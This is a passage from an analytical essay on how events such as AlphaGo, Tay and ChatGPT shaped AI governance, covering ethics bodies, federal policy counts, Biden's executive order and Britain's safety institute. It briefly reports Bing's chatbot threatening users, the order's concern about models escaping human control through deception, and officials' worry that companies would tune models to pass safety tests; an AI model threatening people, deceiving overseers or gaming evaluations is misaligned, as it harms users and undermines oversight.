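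The match probably hastened the plan by making AI more urgent to leaders who already had several technology programmes. The comparison with Sputnik fits in a way that many people who make it don't intend, since the United States had already announced its own satellite project two years before the Soviet launch.

Like South Korea's programme, China's plan was mainly about investment and industry. Its output targets for the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan by 2020, about ten times the estimated figure for 2017, and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, with many wishes and little explanation of how to fulfil them.

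Yet the plan also called for laws, ethical norms and ways to supervise safety, which Triolo and his co-author Graham Webster thought unusually farsighted. A lost game of Go gives no obvious reason to write rules on ethics, and the advisers who credited the match spoke of ambition and investment. The safety provisions more likely came from discussions among Chinese officials and scholars in the months before the plan, when, according to Creemers and colleagues, safety was a major topic. Ding found that some Chinese researchers were already studying foreign ethical guidelines, while other leading figures dismissed such talk as philosophising. In 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry issued eight principles for responsible AI.

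### DeepMind's own ethics bodies

DeepMind had promised ethical oversight of its work before AlphaGo existed, and its founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the company's sale to Google in January 2014. Neither company ever published a list of the board's members. Later accounts describe one meeting, held at Elon Musk's company SpaceX in 2015, and no lasting body after it. The board was the obvious place for any further oversight prompted by AlphaGo's success, but there is no public sign that the March 2016 match revived it.

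In October 2017 the company opened DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit whose outside advisers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle. AlphaGo had made DeepMind famous by then, but a scandal over medical data was more recent. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator had ruled that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app. Critics connected the unit with the ruling. Three months could have been enough time to speed up an announcement, but probably not to plan the unit and recruit its advisers from scratch.

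The unit could publish research on the effects of AI, but it had no power to stop a DeepMind product. In 2016 DeepMind also appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its health work and report publicly, but the panel ended when Google took over the health team in 2018. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused DeepMind's request for a separate legal structure, which the founders had sought for years so that Google alone would not control powerful AI.

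More recent DeepMind publications refer to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council. The company has had some kind of ethics body for most of its history, but each new one has depended on the company or its owner. The health panel was the most open to outside scrutiny and lasted about two years.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016, six months after the AlphaGo match and Tay. It is the hardest case to judge because two of its founders, Google and Microsoft, were the companies behind those events. Google's seat on the board went to DeepMind, and Horvitz represented Microsoft.

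The founders of the Partnership on AI knew one another and had been discussing the dangers of AI for some time. The launch photograph shows Horvitz, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM. In January 2015 all four had signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial. Horvitz wrote on the Partnership's website that it grew out of "early discussions among colleagues", but he gave no date for them.

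In public, the founders mostly talked about trust and cooperation. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reports that Ralf Herbrich of Amazon hoped to "improve customer trust" and that LeCun said researchers took people's trust seriously. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote about removing barriers between the companies' research teams. None of these statements mentions Tay or AlphaGo, though companies seldom mention a member's embarrassments in a joint announcement.

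Parloff thought the companies wanted, at least in part, to calm public fears about lost jobs and robots taking over. He mentioned AlphaGo only to explain what DeepMind was. His example of the fears was Werner Herzog's film *Lo and Behold*, in which Musk worries that automated investors might start wars to make money. The companies also had a political reason to act. The White House had held public workshops on AI that summer and was preparing its first report, so a voluntary organisation would show that the industry was already dealing with the problem.

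One possible link between the Partnership and March 2016 is Nadella's June essay, in which he wrote that it was time for "greater coordination and collaboration on A.I.", as Arizona State University's *Human-robot partnerships have potential* (2016) reported. If Tay shaped that essay, it may have somewhat influenced the Partnership too. But Nadella spoke for only one of the five companies, and The New York Times was reporting on the group's meetings by the start of September, so talks may well have been under way when he wrote. On this evidence, Tay and AlphaGo coincided with the Partnership's formation but did not cause it.

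The Partnership on AI has lasted ten years, longer than many ethics bodies from that period. Its own history, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists guidelines on manipulated media, publishing risky research, pay and conditions for people who label data, and releasing large models. In 2020, the Partnership opened a public database of AI failures, which now holds more than 1,000 reports. Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data workers in 2022. In 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the BBC, reported on how they had applied its framework for AI-generated media.

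At the launch, the founders said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. By 2023 it was holding a policy forum, and in 2025 it contributed to the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The organisation has moved closer to lawmaking than its founders said it would, although giving expert advice is not the same as lobbying.

The Partnership on AI has staff and survives changes of leadership, but it can't force a member to do anything. Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned over this weakness in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society groups had a shrinking role in the Partnership, and that it had found no sign that membership changed how the companies behaved or made them consult such groups regularly. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was not going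 to support while some of its members sold the technology. The Chinese company Baidu left the same year but cited the cost of membership.

Access Now was only one of about a hundred members, and the adoptions the Partnership has since listed count against Access Now's harshest conclusion. But members reported most of these adoptions themselves. In 2026 the Partnership announced a public tracker of such reports and a yearly assessment of whether they lead to results, with some independent people helping to guide the method. It said responsible AI needs evidence that organisations are keeping their commitments, which is close to what Access Now had said was missing six years earlier.

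## What government documents and news coverage mention

Participants' accounts of an event such as Tay depend on what they remember and what they are willing to admit in public. Counting what officials and journalists wrote at the time avoids relying on memory, but these writers may still have left out things they were unwilling to say publicly.

### Events in federal AI documents

Schiff made such a count for the early years of American AI policy. He started with 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key strategic texts on AI, then dropped a duplicate and two that hardly discussed the subject. The remaining 63 include strategies, technical reports, budgets and statements of ethical principles from bodies such as the White House and the Defense Department. He went through about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions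 and events they mentioned.

Schiff called some events "traditional" and others "transformative", after two approaches to technology policy. The traditional approach treats a technology as a source of economic growth and military strength, and leaves most decisions to experts and companies. The transformative approach gives more weight to social and ethical aims and to public participation. Schiff classed a technical advance, a military development abroad, a company's adoption of AI and a victory at a board game as traditional events, and scandals, disasters and protests as transformative ones.

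He found 274 mentions of events, and nearly 96 percent were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, while only ten mentioned a transformative one (a scandal, disaster or protest). The 2,300 pages contained about a dozen mentions of transformative events, so most of those ten documents probably had just one. At least 13 documents mentioned no event of either kind. The documents mentioned very few of the incidents that journalists had covered heavily, such as wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars.

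Contests such as AlphaGo's match have their own label, "games", within the traditional group. As a typical passage, Schiff quotes a 2019 document in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited chess and Go as examples of AI outperforming people, using Go as evidence of technical progress. Similarly, South Korea and China had responded to the match mainly with investment. Films have no label, so the study can't show how often officials mentioned them.

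Some of Schiff's choices make the 96 percent look more striking than it is. He defined a focusing event much more loosely than Birkland did, and included developments with no clear date or place. Most of the traditional events would not meet Birkland's definition, because they were gradual or harmed nobody. Schiff also classed experts' warnings as traditional, although Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning about danger. But he found that their warnings hardly appeared, so reclassifying them would change little. The small number of scandals and disasters is a more reliable result, because it doesn't depend on how broadly he defined everything else.

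Schiff labelled all the documents himself and rechecked some for consistency, but nobody tested whether a second reader would label them the same way. He generally skipped footnotes and appendices, where a report might well cite an incident. Most of the texts come from the executive branch, so the study leaves out congressional hearings, lobbying and private meetings, and can't show what influenced individual legislators. It also ends almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

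### Problems without the incidents

Federal officials raised ethics in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59. They raised fairness or bias as a problem in 41 documents, and human or civil rights in 25. But innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Schiff found that officials often brought up ethics in an introduction and said less about it when they discussed solutions. Sometimes they valued ethics mainly because a trusting public would adopt AI faster.

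Officials wrote about bias without naming the biased systems that had been in the news. Overall, they mentioned problems about 17 times as often as events. Schiff separately counted indicators, meaning statistics and other signs that a problem exists. Of these, 16 percent were transformative, compared with about 4 percent of events.

Representatives Lieu and Moran named two recent incidents when they introduced their kill-switch bill. Legislators who need support for a bill have a reason to mention something frightening. Agency staff usually have less reason, and many of Schiff's documents were responses to a presidential order, so staff didn't need to give another reason for writing them.

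### Thirty years of news coverage

Journalists have no such reason to avoid incidents, so if a film or a failure had started a lasting wave of interest in AI, newspaper archives should show it. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. (Horvitz also co-founded Microsoft's Aether committee.) Three paid readers rated each paragraph's optimism and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

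Coverage fell after 1987, when a slump in the AI industry began, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Fast says in a HackerNoon summary of the research, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI's share of the newspaper's articles more than quadrupled from 2009 to 2016.

Fast and Horvitz call the cause of this rise "unclear". They note that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California. The meeting was part of the work of the panel on AI's effects that Horvitz had convened in 2008–2009. If that story contributed to the rise, an expert body helped create the public interest, which reverses the usual account of an event leading to an institution. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, which covered the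 launch of the Partnership on AI, Horvitz stressed technical progress, pointing to more data, faster computers and better algorithms over the previous five to seven years.

News coverage does reflect individual events. "Chess" became one of the keywords most closely associated with AI articles in the late 1990s, after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. But the sustained rise in coverage came a dozen years later. "Science fiction" was most closely associated with AI in the early 1990s, when coverage was low, which gives little support to the idea that films drove the later boom. Articles discussing AI in fiction did become more common over the whole period.

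Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the technology more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. This trend is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted if even one reader marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs were marked wrongly. However, they found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Their data end two months after Tay and the AlphaGo match, too soon to show whether either had a lasting effect on coverage.

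*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) uses weekly data from 2017 to 2019 to compare 5,773 New York Times articles on AI with 4.9 million public tweets and 1,477 tweets by members of Congress. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress tweeted about AI 22 percent more than their baseline that week. When newspaper coverage rose by one standard deviation, they tweeted about it 13 percent more.

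For tweets and articles about ethics, neither link was statistically significant, even though ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half. Members sent only 413 such tweets in three years, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Schiff also warns that his model omits focusing events. A crash or scandal could make journalists, the public and legislators all write about AI in the same week without influencing one another.

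### Where the counts jump after 2022

The clearest jump in the American figures came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most of the evidence is in two yearly surveys from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has figures up to 2024, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds some for 2025.

| Measure | Counts |
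|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 171 in 2023, 221 in 2024 |
| Federal regulations on AI | 1 in 2016, 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024, 58 in 2025 |
| AI laws passed by US states | 1 in 2016, 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024, 150 in 2025 |
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023, 1,889 in 2024 |
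| AI laws passed in 114 countries | 30 in 2023, 40 in 2024 |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT's launch. The number of AI bills proposed in Congress almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, which implies 75 or 80 in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2023. Congress passed only four AI bills in 2024. State laws and federal regulations increased most in 2024. If the launch mattered, the number of witnesses should rise before the number of laws, because a committee can call a witness within weeks but a legislature usually needs months to pass a law. But there were also other launches and many public warnings about AI in 2023, and yearly totals can't separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

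The international figures fit the ChatGPT explanation less well. The number of new AI laws reached a record in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT launched, and fell in 2023. According to Stanford HAI, mentions of AI in legislatures grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024, an average of about 32 percent a year, but grew only 21 percent in 2024. American states had also started early, considering more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). ChatGPT may have hastened lawmaking in the United States, but legislators there and elsewhere were already working on AI laws.

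Some changes in these counts have nothing to do with AI. For example, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years. These four states passed about 31 AI laws in 2025, based on a comparison of the state totals in Stanford HAI's two surveys. Without those laws, the number of new state AI laws would have fallen from 131 in 2024 to about 119 in 2025.

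Counts of AI laws also depend on the definition used. Stanford HAI counts any state law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and its total grew by 15 percent from 2024 to 2025. The *2025 State of State AI Policy* (2025), by the government-relations firm MultiState, counts 99 state laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, an increase of 45 percent. Searching for a phrase also brings in laws that are mostly about something else, such as a French law on online piracy that mentions AI as a tool for the regulator. The totals measure how often the government acted on AI, but not how strictly. The number of federal regulations barely changed in 2025, although the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order and was trying to loosen the rules.

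Sudden attention can also change who takes part in a debate. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months. The tone became more critical mainly because sceptical people joined the discussion, much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. People with programming skills tended to tweet early and favourably, while people in writing jobs came later and were more doubtful. In Congress, companies supplied 13 percent of witnesses at AI hearings in 2017–2018 and 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26 to 15 percent. More hearings may therefore give companies more chances to present their own proposals, whatever event prompted them.

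### Why recollections and documents differ

Participants in several of the case histories remember a film or a scandal as important, but federal officials seldom named one in Schiff's documents. Perhaps the incidents mattered less than participants think. Researchers could test this with records from before an incident. If a draft of Microsoft's AI principles from February 2016 already contained the points about testing and accountability, Tay could not have been their source.

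Officials may also have had incidents in mind but left them out of the published text. Schiff suggests that executive agencies may be less inclined than others to discuss scandals. If so, internal emails and early drafts should mention incidents that the final versions omit, and researchers could request these records under freedom of information laws. The declassified papers on NSDD-145, Reagan's directive on computer security, are such records, and even the early draft doesn't mention *WarGames*. That weakens this explanation in Reagan's case, though officials could have discussed the film without writing it down.

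An incident may also reach officials indirectly. A newspaper might report on a biased system, readers might become concerned, and two years later someone in an agency might add a paragraph on fairness without knowing where the concern began. Schiff allows for this possibility too. To test it, researchers would need to date many incidents and compare agencies. If the Justice Department's documents on facial recognition change after a wrongful arrest but the Energy Department's documents stay the same, the arrest is a more likely cause than a general rise in interest.

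A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of evidence concern different people. The recollections come mainly from company leaders, campaigners and people around presidents, while agency staff wrote most of Schiff's documents, so both could be accurate. Researchers could check by having at least two people apply the same labels to hearings, company records and agency reports. Jacobson and colleagues have collected some of the material for state legislatures, surveying 129 legislators in 44 states and studying debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Transcripts of debates are especially useful because they record the reasons legislators gave before anyone knew how the law would turn out.

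There is some experimental evidence that stories engage legislators. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the organisation. The stories engaged legislators as much as the expert information did. Legislators were also as responsive to emails about social and ethical effects as to emails about economics and international competition, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). A legislator who responds to an email may not vote for a bill. But if advocates use stories in private and agencies use statistics in public, official documents will understate the influence of incidents.

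Much of the gap probably comes from who was writing, since legislators such as Lieu and Moran do name incidents when it helps their case. An incident's absence from an official text is therefore only weak evidence that it had no influence.

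## The year after ChatGPT, step by step

Yearly totals show that American officials did much more about AI in 2023 than in 2022, but not the order in which they acted after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That order gives a better idea of what the launch prompted and what officials were already preparing.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2022 | China adopts rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made or AI-altered text, images and sound |
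| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | EU governments agree their position on the AI Act |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause in training larger models |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority acts against ChatGPT |
| 11 April 2023 | China publishes draft rules on generative AI |
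| 24 April 2023 | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on AI models |
| 4 May 2023 | Four company heads meet officials at the White House |
| 16 May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive testifies in the US Senate |
| 19–21 May 2023 | Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies start the Hiroshima process on AI |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a statement on extinction risk |
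| 13 July 2023 | China publishes its final rules on generative AI |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 26 July 2023 | Four companies found the Frontier Model Forum |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, and the G7 publishes a code of conduct |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts a summit at Bletchley Park, and the first AI safety institutes open |

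Governments did little about ChatGPT in its first three months. Most official steps came after mid-March, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already threatened users and OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model. ChatGPT's launch could still have prompted these steps, since governments need time to react. But the delay also fits research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which policy windows open as experience of a problem accumulates.

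### Warnings in the spring

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who told reporters about Biden and *Mission: Impossible*, led the White House's work on AI. That spring he met Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, according to the Politico profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. They told him that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, would soon be able to find holes in computer code instantly and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that the technology could shake the foundations of American life.

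Harris had easy access to the White House because Reed had helped to set up the Center in 2018. In October, Reed gave the same three-second figure when he told the Associated Press what had alarmed Biden. He could have found it elsewhere, since Microsoft researchers had published it in January. Still, we can rarely trace a campaign group's example so closely to a president.

The Future of Life Institute tried to influence officials by appealing to the public. In an open letter on 22 March, it asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. No leading company announced a pause. But the letter also listed measures for governments, including tracking large concentrations of computing power and marking AI-generated content. Seven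 months later, Biden's order included versions of both. Other people were proposing the same measures, so the letter may not have been their source.

Italy's data protection authority already had the staff and legal power to act, so it did not need a policy window and moved faster than any legislature. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object to it, and adding an age check. The authority relied on the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018 and which it had used in February against Replika, a companion chatbot.

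### Company heads in Washington and London

On 4 May the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, went to the White House, where officials told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Twelve days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee and proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023) says some executives "practically begged" for regulation and quotes Altman's warning that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Two senators included licensing in an outline for a bill that September, but Congress did not create the agency.

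Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 24 May. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people who knew about the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised the visitors by asking about risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war.

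This description fits a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on that scale. All three men signed it, but the Center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it beforehand, or the witnesses may have conflated the two events, making the statement look like a cause of a conversation that came before it.

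### What the companies agreed to

Reed's office worked with the companies on a list of commitments they might accept, and seven agreed to it on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September, bringing the total to the 15 mentioned in the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach*.

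Most of the promises about generative models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so these did not apply to GPT-4. Some of the promises described things the companies already did. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, it had published a short list of good practices for language models with two smaller companies, Cohere and AI21 Labs. The promises were new in that competitors made the same ones to a government, in public, on the same day, which later let researchers score the companies on how well they kept them.

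Some critics called the commitments toothless. Administration officials replied that this was what they could achieve in a month. No public record shows that anyone in the White House was drafting such commitments before ChatGPT, so the launches of late 2022 and early 2023 probably prompted them.

Five days after the White House ceremony, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and shares good practice. This fulfilled one of the commitments they had just made in July, which was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. ChatGPT influenced the Forum only through those commitments.

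### Where Biden's order came from

Tim Wu, who advised Biden on competition policy, told Politico that in early 2021, at the start of Biden's presidency, Reed listed the main problems in technology policy on a card, with AI last. In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 73 pages of voluntary guidance on matters such as privacy and unfair algorithms. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office, had worked on it for months under Reed's guidance. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered on its promises?* traces Biden's whole approach to AI back to this document.

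By the end of 2022, a privacy bill had failed in Congress. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, the failure strengthened the view that Congress was too slow to regulate technology and that the White House would have to use its own powers. This change in Kingdon's politics stream was unrelated to ChatGPT.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) cites the Blueprint and directs officials to extend the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Congress had asked for the framework two years earlier.

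Another section directed the commerce secretary to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. This extended an order on cloud customers that Donald Trump issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Even the plan for checking orders for synthetic DNA, which someone might use to make a biological weapon, was to draw on existing government guidance.

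The main new part of the order was its reporting rules for AI developers, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The rules covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that could escape human control through deception.

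A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government three things:

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it was protecting that work
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they kept them secure
- how the model had done in "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Researchers estimated that OpenAI had used about a fifth of the higher figure to train GPT-4, so the rules, like the July commitments, applied mostly to models that did not exist yet. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. But the order did not let the government block a model's release, whatever the tests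 found.

Researchers outside government had been preparing ideas of this kind. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a paper that governments should build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, the think tank where Willis Ware had warned about networked computers, had helped draft the order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until 2022. In 2023 RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks. Matheny resembles Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, since he had a proposal, the money to develop it, and former colleagues in office.

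The Washington Examiner reports that after a phone call with Biden in June, Barack Obama joined several conversations with the chief of staff, the national security adviser and Reed.

Civil rights groups had to work to keep their concerns in the order. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Politico in late summer that she and her allies were trying to stop generative AI from crowding out older problems such as biased algorithms. She was "thrilled" with the result, which included a request that the housing secretary look into AI screening that might break housing law. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) also lists easier visas for AI experts, a study of jobs, and help for small companies among the order's provisions.

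Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), wrote that the "111-page laundry list" looked like an attempt to cover up a growing split between Washington's AI factions. Reed said of present and future harms, "My job is to lose sleep over both."

ChatGPT and the models that followed it hastened the order by moving AI up Reed's list and adding new worries to it. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, found that ChatGPT's popularity shifted American policymakers' attention from harmful uses of AI to the dangerous capabilities of the models. The order fits this description. Its sections on discrimination continued the Blueprint, but no government draft of its reporting rules is known from before the launch, so those rules are the part that most plausibly resulted from it.

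### How Britain came to found a safety institute

The British government changed course on AI during 2023. In a policy paper of 29 March, it promised a "pro-innovation" approach, with no new AI law and no new regulator. On 24 April it announced a £100 million taskforce, at first giving as much emphasis to helping Britain build and use AI models as to making them safe. In June, Sunak told a technology conference that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety.

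Matt Clifford did much to connect the proposal with the people in power. He had co-founded an investment company for start-ups, chaired the government's agency for high-risk research, and was on first-name terms with the heads of the main AI companies. A profile in TIME credits him with helping to design the taskforce that spring, modelled on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. He later led the negotiations for the Bletchley summit while serving as vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. The Frontier AI Taskforce presented this overlap as a sign of good coordination in its first progress report. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had published an essay in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like" AI, became the taskforce's chair in June.

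At the Downing Street meeting, Sunak persuaded the three company heads to let the taskforce test their models before release. He announced this in June as "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what the phrase meant. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, the parameters that make up the finished model. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for it too. Officials dropped the request once they saw they could test the models through an ordinary chat interface.

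Officials still worried that the companies would watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep records of the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. For example, a tester could ask for equally detailed help with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

The UK government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November (Digital Policy Alert, *Established AI Safety Institute*). Markson (2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*) reports that the institute took over only the safety research and testing. The science ministry kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the country's AI industry. The institute also got priority access to new national supercomputers (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new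 AI Safety Institute*).

The United States announced its own institute, inside NIST, during the same summit. Two days earlier, Biden had ordered NIST to write testing guidelines, so the institute's staff could begin with those. TIME puts the institute's budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. The dates support her, since the March policy paper had no plan for a safety institute. The government had already written in its AI strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk of a highly general AI that did not share human aims, but it had not set up a body to test for that risk. The alarm of spring 2023 probably led the government to create the institute, with Clifford and Hogarth influencing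 its form.

### Two governments that had started earlier

The European Union and China were both preparing rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, which is evidence against the claim that ChatGPT caused governments to regulate it.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring and policing. This left a gap for models that people can use for almost anything, as the Future of Life Institute told the EU in 2021. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of the EU (where national governments negotiate laws), added a clause on general-purpose systems that would have exempted most of them. France, the next chair, proposed in May 2022 that developers of general-purpose systems meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems.

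EU governments had settled their text of the AI Act by mid-November 2022, and ministers approved it on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's launch, so they can hardly have written any of it in response. Their text left the Commission to work out later how the duties would apply to general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for detailed duties on developers, and the final deal of December 2023 kept a version of these. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, every developer of a general-purpose model must publish information about its training data, and those whose models pose "systemic" risks must also evaluate them, manage the risks and protect them from attack.

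ChatGPT's launch changed the EU's AI Act, which was already under negotiation, and may also have delayed it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the proposed binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, and the dispute nearly prevented a deal.

China's internet regulator finalized AI rules faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. It published draft deep-synthesis rules in January 2022 and adopted them ten months later, on 25 November. These rules covered programs that write text and answer questions as well as those that fake videos, so on paper they already applied to a service like ChatGPT. The regulator still published a separate draft on generative AI in April 2023, and it issued the final version three months later, in July. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but the search company Baidu had released a rival in March, and other companies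 were preparing theirs.

The final Chinese rules were much looser than the draft. Christodorescu and colleagues note that officials dropped a demand for guaranteed truthfulness and added articles on promoting the industry. They also limited the rules to services for the public, which left out research and internal uses such as industrial automation. ChatGPT's launch therefore seems to have hastened the new rules and made officials more anxious to keep up with American companies.

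In both places the launch sped up or changed work that had begun without it. The voluntary commitments and the British institute are more likely to exist because of the launch. Neither the United States nor Britain was preparing a general AI law, so their officials had more reason to start something new, and they could arrange voluntary commitments and set up testing bodies without legislative approval.

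### Did the launch give companies more power?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, call ChatGPT a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. They argue that these companies now influence all three of Kingdon's streams (problems, policies and politics), and they add a fourth stream, technology, which the companies largely control. DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* summarises how the companies influence the problem stream: they carry out AI research, and their platforms and search engines affect which issues the public hears about. In a 2026 follow-up, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal and colleagues compare the companies to Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs but say the companies have far greater reach.

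Several of the year's events support this argument. In 2022 Nelson's office wrote a Blueprint that many technology companies would have disliked, but in 2023 Reed's office asked the companies for ideas and drafted a text they could accept. The British government dropped its request for model weights because it needed the companies' goodwill. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes governments as complicit in the industry's interference with regulation.

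The companies had less influence where governments could rely on the law. Italy got changes from OpenAI within a month, and Biden's reporting rules did not depend on the companies' consent. The launch gave the companies more access to officials, but they had been lobbying before it. In September 2022, eight months before Altman asked the Senate for regulation, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was not high-risk in itself.

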